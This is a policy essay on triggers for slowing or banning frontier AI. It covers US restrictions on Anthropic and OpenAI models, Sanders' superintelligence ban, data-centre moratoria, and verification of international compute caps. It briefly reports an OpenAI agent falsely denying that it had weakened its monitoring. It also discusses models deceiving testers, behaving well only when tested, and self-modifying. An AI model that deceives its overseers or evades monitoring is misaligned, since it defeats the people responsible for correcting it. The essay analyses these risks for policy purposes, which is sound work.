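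Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes these statements in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat a request from the same government as optional. Kessler's testimony supports Conner's argument better than any inference about OpenAI's thinking. Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread when its developer ignores the route in the June order.

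OpenAI had none of the application rules, deadlines or appeal rights that a normal licensing system provides. An agreed delay is also hard to challenge. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit requirement with no statute behind it, but someone has to sue first, and a company that has agreed to wait is unlikely to. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

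### The framework that the government won't publish

The agencies appear to have finished the framework on time. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, then sued. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government responded on 30 October by withholding all 30 records, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

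The government cited three exemptions for the framework, which broadly protect classified material, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal discussion. The framework may well contain classified details, but Trump's order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. The exemption for internal discussion fits drafts better than a finished document that companies are supposed to use.

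The secrecy leaves basic questions unanswered. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before its release. Members of Congress are trying to write laws on the same subject, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that they need to see the administration's framework first.

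### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from Trump's new term for AI. The executives at the meeting included Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

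The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits for frontier models, and left open the possibility of later legislation (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). The measures include internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards. They are not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

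The reported terms specify who should monitor a model, but not which findings would require a company to slow down or stop, or for how long. An auditor could discover a serious problem and the company could continue without breaking its commitments. Regular audits would still be useful if lawmakers later set a trigger, because someone must already be in a position to notice that a company has crossed the threshold.

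### Discretion or published criteria

There is a good case for letting officials act without a list. On 12 June the government had no benchmark or framework, so a rule requiring published criteria would have prevented it from acting. Officials may also have intelligence about who is trying to steal or misuse a model, and they cannot publish a working jailbreak as proof. Sanders adds that a classified process gives the government more leeway over which models to cover, though it requires much more trust.

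Most of this justifies keeping evidence and test questions secret, but not the rules. OpenAI publishes its definition of a Critical cyber capability, and the definition doesn't help anyone hack. The government could likewise publish which kinds of capability concern it, who decides, how quickly they must decide, and what a company has to do to get a restriction lifted.

Commerce could publish a list without losing much speed, because it could issue the first emergency order before the list. It has often sent private letters to chip exporters before issuing public rules. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could list the worrying technical features in an existing holding category of its export regulations, which would tell every developer whether its models were covered. The FRONTIER Act's temporary orders take a similar approach. Kessler, however, told Congress that he did not think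 more regulation "equates to more national security".

Customers can plan for a delay they know about, but Fable 5 disappeared in an evening. War on the Rocks argues that every unpredictable pause pushes businesses and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. It calls for a standing body with the kind of powers that Trump's order disclaimed. Developers also learn little from an unexplained restriction. A company that wants to avoid Anthropic's experience knows to talk to officials early, but not how good its safeguards have to be.

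An administration could also abuse its discretion over who gets early access. Conner imagines one that secretly names one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. There is no sign that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the list of partners is secret.

### What the record shows about motive

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. The suspicion is reasonable, because Lutnick acted through a private letter, without an interagency review, over flaws that Anthropic says a competitor's model could find without a jailbreak. Just Security found no clear reason why Anthropic's models were singled out.

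Other facts count against revenge as the motive. Within two weeks the administration had also restricted OpenAI, which was not in a similar fight. It lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks, after technical negotiations that it could have prolonged if it wanted to hurt the company. Nor did the administration invent the danger, since Mythos's hacking abilities were public knowledge. Even Conner, who thinks the administration has earned no benefit of the doubt, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

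A third explanation is that officials wanted to make the voluntary system work. They had reportedly asked Anthropic not to release the model, and Anthropic released it anyway. OpenAI got a similar request before its launch, complied, and never received a letter. This would explain the difference in treatment without assuming a grudge over the Pentagon, and it matches what Kessler said about companies that do not follow the route in the order. It would also mean that Anthropic's refusal to cooperate was at least as much a trigger as the model's capabilities.

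The public record is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be. Commerce could narrow them down by publishing the date and main conclusions of the evaluation that Kessler mentioned. The security explanation would look much stronger if CAISI finished that evaluation before 12 June and had also tried Amazon's technique on OpenAI's models.

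## The proposed superintelligence ban and data-centre moratoria

The Trump administration restricted models in June 2026 without publishing what would trigger another restriction. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would instead write a list of forbidden traits into criminal law. Sanders had introduced a bill in March to stop new data centres from being built, partly because of harms such as higher power prices, which have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Neither bill has become law.

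### What the bill would ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligent if it beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The bill sets no condition for lifting the ban, so Congress would have to pass another law to end it.

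The sponsors narrowed the first definition shortly before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 3 September summary by Sanders and Casar, had included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and many people would say models already on sale do that. The definition's scope still depends heavily on which humans a court would use for comparison. Current models beat the average adult at most written tests, but beating the best specialist in every field is much harder.

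The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Europe uses the same threshold, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

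This release condition is easy to check, but it depends on how quickly the government can set up a department, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and writing weak rules.

Sanders prefers a stop to the gradual pacing that Amodei wants. He said that when you are racing towards a cliff, you "hit the brakes" rather than "just ease up on the gas pedal."

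### The precursor traits

The broadest part of the bill covers "precursor" characteristics, meaning those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits on the list, and that this includes deployment inside a company. The six include:

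- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

Banning precursors makes sense in principle, because a government that waited for a superintelligence to appear might be too late to ban it. Three of these traits resemble the tripwires that Karnofsky proposed in 2024. But Karnofsky would let a developer continue once it had strong enough safeguards, while the bill bans the traits regardless of safeguards.

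**Hacking** is the trait current models most clearly have. OpenAI's Astra, on sale since September, broke into the UK institute's hardest simulated network. Vetted defenders can usually get it to write an exploit, and OpenAI itself has the model without any of the limits, although it could argue that the public version lacks the trait because ordinary users rarely succeed.

Whether a model has the trait of **automating AI research** depends on how a court reads the words. No model can yet do the whole job, but if automating part of it is enough, every good coding assistant has the trait. "Greatly accelerate" is just as hard to apply. Progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in pace, and METR tentatively credits AI with most of the acceleration. Reason says it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

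**Deceiving humans** is far too broad if a court takes it literally. One of OpenAI's agents falsely denied having weakened its monitoring, and legislators have reason to fear such behaviour. But a literal reading would also cover Pluribus, a 2019 poker program that bluffed professional players and won. California's reporting law is better worded, because it covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls or monitoring.

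The phrase "self-modification" has a similar problem. It could cover both an agent that edits the program it runs in, which is fairly routine, and one that retrains itself unsupervised, which would be much more alarming. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that leading models can already write and refine their own software.

### Would it outlaw today's AI?

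Reason objects that the bill would ban models that people already use. The best evidence for this comes from the sponsors, who said in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the sponsors' list of forbidden traits.

Casar had told reporters in September that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The pause does leave smaller models alone, but that does not address an objection about the traits. A supporter could reply more directly that the bill is meant to outlaw some of today's models, because a model that can break into hardened computers is dangerous whether or not it is already on the market.

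That position is coherent but hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. If the ban on traits continued after the pause, the new department could hardly charter any frontier model, and its approval process would apply mostly to models that nobody was very worried about. Congress could fix this by letting the department approve a model with a listed trait if its developer shows that the safeguards are adequate. The ban would then become an if-then commitment with the force of law.

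Violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American criminal law usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A company that tested its model and could not rule out a forbidden trait would therefore be in more legal danger than one that had not tested. Prosecutors could argue that avoiding the tests was reckless too, but requiring tests would be a more reliable solution.

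Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group also worried about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, saying it wanted a more measured approach. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

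### Casar's narrower ban

In November Casar began to promote a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the next Congress. He thinks it might attract some Republicans. The ban would last until people had better control of the situation, a reasonable aim but too vague to serve as a condition for lifting it.

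When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which doesn't help much because it mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. If he copied that bill's trait about automating or accelerating research, the skinny bill would also have the September bill's worst ambiguity.

Casar could avoid this by banning an activity instead of an ability. For example, the law could forbid companies to let AI design and train a more capable model unless named employees had approved each training run and could explain the main changes. Companies could still use AI to write code, and inspectors could check the approval records. But tired or hurried employees might approve whatever the AI proposed. The rule would keep humans involved, but unlike a waiting period, which delays the use of a new model, it would not necessarily slow anything down.

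### Scientific consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that Sanders's data-centre bill cites the statement's two conditions for lifting a ban. Scientists would have to reach a "broad" consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and the public would have to support it strongly. The September bill includes neither condition, so Congress could repeal its ban while most scientists objected, or keep it after they were all satisfied.

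The statement also defines superintelligence more strictly, as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so the proposed ban would not apply to today's models.

Certifying a scientific consensus would be difficult because experts would have to agree about a system that nobody had built yet, and they are far from agreement now. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. This sensitivity to wording would make a survey a risky test of consensus. Somebody would also have to choose the experts. Many of the most knowledgeable work for companies that want to build the system, and excluding them would remove much of the relevant knowledge.

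A government testing office could do part of the job. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI and help Congress judge whether such systems could reach superintelligence. Test results would give scientists evidence to agree on, but officials at one department cannot declare that a consensus exists. A standing panel could do so if it had published rules on membership and conflicts of interest, voted in secret, and knew in advance what majority counted as "broad". Setting that majority at 95% rather than 70% would let a small minority keep the ban in place indefinitely.

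Public support is easier to measure but just as hard to define. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with the statement, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The question assumes proof of safety, so we can infer little from the answers about how people would respond to a disputed claim of safety. The United States has no national referendum, so the most realistic test is a vote in Congress, whose members would at least have to defend their votes. But Congress does not represent people in other countries, who would share the risk.

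### Proposals to stop building data centres

The 2025 statement is about a technology that does not exist yet, while people who live near existing data centres have more immediate complaints. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it. State legislators, a city council and a power company have proposed or adopted narrower pauses.

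| Who proposed or adopted it | Main grounds | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, March 2026 (federal bill) | Lack of safeguards; jobs, electricity costs, local communities, the environment | A new law that expressly ends it |
| Two New York legislators, February 2026 (state bill) | Power prices, water, pollution | At least three years, while state agencies study the effects and write rules |
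| St. Charles, Missouri, August 2025 (city council vote) | A planned project near the city's drinking-water wells | One year |
| AEP Ohio, March 2023 (power company's decision) | Too little transmission capacity | New terms for large customers, which the state regulator approved in July 2025 |

The federal bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. The halt would last until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. According to Converge Digest, that law is supposed to ensure that AI products are safe and effective, protect workers who might lose their jobs, and prevent harmful effects on electricity costs, local communities and the environment. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar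 protections, presumably to stop companies from building abroad instead.

It would be easy to tell when this moratorium had ended, but the list of goals has no legal force over a later Congress, which could end the moratorium with a one-sentence law that contained no protections. The real purpose seems to be bargaining power, since companies that want new data centres would have a strong reason to support a law on AI safety and jobs. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors want time to create strong federal rules, and that Sanders fears Congress is "totally unprepared" for what is coming.

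A construction ban is a slow and imprecise way to restrain frontier AI. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres and, if computing power became scarce, shift it from customers to research. Algorithms would also keep improving. The ban on upgrades would limit growth more, because it would stop companies from replacing old chips with newer ones. But it would affect hospital diagnostic software as well as frontier models.

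### Should ordinary harms slow AI research?

Higher power bills and lost jobs are externalities, costs that fall on people who are not party to the activity. The standard economic argument for acting on them is that a company that does not pay the full cost of a project will build too much, too fast. The costs can be large. PJM, which runs the power grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants in advance to be available. For the year from June 2025, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the resulting bill to data centres, including ones not yet built. That is roughly $140 for each of the about 65 million people PJM serves, though businesses paid part of it.

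Fairness is another argument for the moratoria. Most triggers cover sudden catastrophes but not harms that build up slowly. People who pay higher electricity bills are complaining about a present harm rather than a hypothetical future model, and a construction permit may be the only decision about AI on which anyone asks their opinion. Opposition to data centres also unites people who disagree about almost everything else. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both oppose them.

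The main objection is that cheaper remedies would address these harms better. Suppose a data centre would earn its owner $500 million and add $100 million to other people's power bills. A moratorium avoids the $100 million cost but gives up the $500 million gain. A charge of $100 million, paid to the affected customers, leaves them no worse off and lets the project go ahead. If the data centre would earn only $50 million, the charge rightly stops it, because the project would cost other people more than it earns.

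Ohio tried something close to this. AEP Ohio had stopped agreeing to connect new data centres around Columbus because its lines could not carry the load. The pause ended once new terms addressed that problem by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of them were speculative.

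Planning rules can handle water in the same way, since a data centre that would drain one town's wells may do no harm beside a large river. Insurance works for accidents frequent enough for insurers to price, and careful operators pay lower premiums. None of these tools would do much about a catastrophe, because no tax could compensate the victims and no insurer could pay the claims. Politicians must also be willing to set the taxes, and the money often goes elsewhere. A town with no power over electricity prices may reasonably use the power it does have and refuse a building permit.

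The objection is strongest when these harms are used as a reason to stop research. If a company halted all training, its existing models would still use electricity and water every time someone asked them a question.

### Could a fall in employment be a trigger?

Jobs are a harder case, because the speed of change is part of the harm. Workers can adapt to a new technology much more easily over twenty years than over two, and a tax on AI would not give them more time unless it also slowed adoption. This would be an argument for slowing down if somebody could measure when AI was destroying jobs too quickly.

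The unemployment rate is published monthly and is hard to manipulate, but it does not identify the cause of job losses. A trigger set at 8% would have been met in 2009 because of a financial crisis and in 2020 because of a pandemic. It might also miss real damage from AI. In August 2025 three Stanford economists used payroll records to estimate that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. Two months later researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings can be right, because if those young workers were 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall would reduce total employment by about a quarter of 1%, which could be indistinguishable from normal monthly variation.

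Asking employers is no more reliable. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, but a company has little to gain from saying yes. The question also doesn't cover jobs that employers decided not to fill.

Researchers can estimate AI's share of job losses by comparing similar occupations, but they need months of data and often disagree about the result. These estimates are good enough to trigger an inquiry, but probably too slow and contestable to trigger a halt to a training run. A halt might not help anyway, because employers could keep replacing staff with the models they already had.

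The United States already has a labour-market trigger that does not depend on why people lost their jobs. When unemployment in a state rises far enough, the federal-state Extended Benefits programme automatically gives more weeks of payments to people who have used up their ordinary unemployment benefits. Nobody has to prove whether a recession, a factory closure or an AI model caused the job losses, because the payments help in every case.

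## International limits: red lines, compute caps and inspection

A US law cannot stop a developer in China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think that if both countries paused, it would take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

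Governments could agree on at least three kinds of limit. They could forbid certain behaviours or uses (red lines), forbid training runs above a set size (compute caps), or keep every country a set time away from reaching a forbidden capability. Inspectors would have to look for different things in each case.

| Design | What inspectors would observe | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | How models behave in tests, and logs of what they did | Hide a model, or train it to behave well when tested |
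| Compute cap | Chips, power use, records of what data centres compute | Hide chips, or find methods that need fewer operations |
| Breakout-time limit | Chips, the strongest permitted models, the state of research | Keep a copy of a banned model, or conceal a research advance |

### Red lines

Chinese and Western scientists drew up one of the best-known lists in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They wrote that no AI system should:

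- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Some of these lines concern what a system does, and others concern what it can do. OpenAI's Astra has probably crossed the cyber line already, at least with its safeguards off. Inspectors would have to test models with the safeguards off to enforce a line about ability, and check logs to enforce a line about actions. The last line is the hardest to check, because a model that crosses it is good at fooling its testers.

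The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, left the choice of red lines to governments. It called for an international agreement on some by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. With less than a month left, the United States and China have published nothing close to such an agreement.

The United States and China have one written red line. According to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, their presidents pledged "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". No inspector checks this pledge, but each government has its own reasons not to let software launch its missiles. A limit on AI research needs inspection much more, because a country that thought secret research would give it a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to cheat.

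### A cap on training compute

MIRI's draft treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. The cap is very low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would forbid training it again, though people could keep using existing models. They chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

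MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an inspection system in which countries would move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve any run above 10^22 operations, and a joint technical body could pause the run if it saw something alarming. Countries could also demand inspections at short notice.

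Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. Sixteen of them would take about five years to reach the cap, so small clusters are fairly safe to leave alone. A data centre with 100,000 chips would reach it in about seven hours. Inspectors visiting once a month could easily miss a forbidden run, so the draft requires constant monitoring at such sites.

Power use would help inspectors find large sites but not small ones. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, while sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home car charger. A cheater could therefore spread a training run over many small sites. Training this way is slower because the chips must exchange data over long distances. The draft restricts research into improving this method.

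The draft also restricts research into algorithms that would greatly reduce the computing needed for powerful AI. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because researchers can develop an idea on paper and test it on a few chips. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to enforce the restriction. The technical body could lower the cap in response to advances it knew about, at first for up to 30 days without the approval of the treaty's governing council, but a country could keep its advances secret.

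The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any fundamental change. Either could therefore keep the ban in force long after the other thought it safe to lift. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, during which the others could take steps to ensure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. But a country that was leaving in order to build it would have little reason to cooperate.

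### Keeping every country a set time away

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of uranium so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. This "breakout time" gave other governments a chance to notice and respond. A proposal from September 2026 would apply the same approach to AI, keeping every country at least two to three years away from fully autonomous self-improvement and from AI that can carry out biological attacks. The margin is large because estimates are poor, and a country that appears to be three years away might be only one year away.

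Training time gives a simple illustration. Suppose a forbidden model needs 10^26 operations and a country has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

| Chips | Algorithms | Time to train the forbidden model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | As today | 29 days |
| 200,000 | As today | 14.5 days |
| 100,000 | Twice as efficient | 14.5 days |
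| 200,000 | Twice as efficient | About 7 days |
| 4,000 | As today | About 2 years |
| 4,000 | Three times as efficient | About 8 months |

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms shortens breakout time as much as doubling the number of chips, but inspectors can count only the chips. The last row uses Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which algorithms become three times as efficient. A country that stayed within a limit of 4,000 chips could cut its breakout time by 16 months in such a year without buying any hardware or using more electricity.

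A country might need longer than this if it had to run experiments first, and less if it could start from a strong existing model. The September proposal therefore limits models as well as chips. It calls for developers to delete the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, on the grounds that AI at that level already speeds up work on its successors. Deletion would be very hard to verify, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive that someone could carry out in a pocket.

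A breakout limit is better targeted than a compute cap because it is meant to leave enough time to react, but it requires someone to estimate how far away a forbidden capability is. METR and Anthropic could not determine whether research at a single company had doubled in speed, even with access to its private data. Two rival governments would find it harder to agree on how many years away a capability is.

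### When a joint slowdown would begin

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, the slowdown begins after a series of alarming models in the late 2020s convinces the American government that it cannot control events while the race continues. The president then proposes a joint regime to China. No measurement triggers the decision. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains that China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. By the same reasoning, the United States has a motive to refuse, at least until it is frightened enough. For real policy, the group suggests a clearer trigger,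 the full automation of software engineering.

According to *Executive summary*, a summary by another writer, both countries first declare their computing infrastructure. The whole world then pauses new training runs, probably by allowing data centres only to run existing models. Training resumes after long negotiations, and companies must publish their algorithms. The two governments raise a shared ceiling on capabilities, then stop again in the mid-2030s at models about as capable as the best human experts, so that these models can help solve alignment.

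This is a slowdown only compared with the pace expected by people who think superintelligence is coming soon. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the scenario's lead author, describes an economy that still roughly doubles every year and leaves only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A details how governments would make computing visible but lacks real decision procedures, which are the other half of a deal. This gap matters most for the ceiling. If American experts thought the next step was safe and Chinese experts disagreed, a unanimity rule would let either country block it, and any other rule would need a judge both accepted.

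Another objection is that chips would pile up during the slowdown, and if the deal failed, both countries could suddenly use them all to race. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this race would be much faster and more dangerous than one without a deal. A failed deal could make things much worse if the risk of AI killing everyone were 10% and a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept progress gradual. This would matter little to someone who thinks AI would almost certainly kill everyone anyway.

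The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's computing if it accepted losing its own. This should discourage both from leaving the agreement. Either country could also threaten this destruction in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, though carrying out the threat would be very expensive.

### Is verification impossible?

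Inspectors could check compliance with an AI treaty by tracking the chips that AI software needs, even if, as sceptics of such a treaty say, nobody can inspect the software itself. Chips are much easier to find. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its science advisers, lists several things that inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much computing power a country has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training. New chips are the easiest to track because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones. It makes about 60 of these machines a year, priced at $200 million or more each.

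Existing chips are harder to find. The AI Futures Project thinks governments could locate 98.5% of them through sales records and the size of the buildings, but the rest could still provide a lot of computing power. In one branch of its scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. At the rate in the worked example, those chips could do 10^26 operations in six days.

The group still expects such a project to need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. According to one reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, it would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, and could not use the best legal models for research without being noticed. The estimate also depends on how many good ideas reach the cheaters, and Plan A would require companies to publish their ideas. To limit this, the group proposes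 making legal progress mainly by adding chips instead of improving algorithms. That would help, but the decade estimate is a guess about research nobody has done yet.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Engineers have proposed several methods:

- **Power sensors.** In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, which can make power use swing. Customers' requests produce a less regular pattern. A cheater could hide the swings by giving the chips useless work.
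- **Slow connections.** Chips in training exchange huge updates, while a finished model mostly sends out text. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, one uncompressed update to a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day. A cheater could compress the updates and send them less often. On one rough estimate training would still be ten times slower, which would stretch the 29-day run to more than nine months.
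- **Workload records.** Devices record the traffic between machines and give inspectors only a digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors later pick random samples, and the owner has to reproduce them from the declared program and inputs.
- **Memory wipes.** Inspectors periodically make the owner erase everything a rack has stored, so that it cannot build up a new model. In an early test this took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

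Inspectors can detect a forbidden run by checking a small random sample of records. If the run leaves 100,000 records and inspectors check one in every 10,000, the chance that they miss it entirely is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. This works only if the chips have recording devices that nobody has tampered with.

Neither country in an AI treaty would trust the other's electronics, and nuclear inspectors have tried and failed for three decades to build complex devices that both sides can trust. A 2026 design avoids this problem by splitting the light in a data centre's cables, so that each country can examine a copy of the signal with its own equipment. The countries would still need a way to tell cheating from a faulty cable, or the first unexplained mismatch could end the treaty.

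The sceptics are therefore wrong about large data centres, where a forbidden run would be hard to hide if both governments accepted the equipment. That equipment is not ready, and Astral Codex Ten says it would take one to two years. A pause before then would have to be much cruder, and AI Futures suggests that governments might have to switch off most of their AI chips for a while. The sceptics are mostly right about secret research. Scher (2025), who helped to write the MIRI treaty, also acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* how hard it is to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

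### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed in writing to talk about AI and to set up a channel for incidents. After their leaders met in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI, but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

This changed when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The governments established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The next exchange was promised by November in the American version and in November in the Chinese one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*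 (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

What is known about the November agreements comes mainly from what officials said afterwards. The leaders met in Shenzhen on the 19th and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also reports that the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and that China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

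The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

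Nothing in the published wording would slow anyone down. The incident channel comes closest to a trigger, but the announcements do not define an incident, set a reporting deadline or specify a response. A government might also learn of an incident too late to warn the other government, as Australia's experience with the Medicare breach suggests. The channel could still prevent a disaster if it let one government assure the other that an attack by runaway agents was not an act of war.

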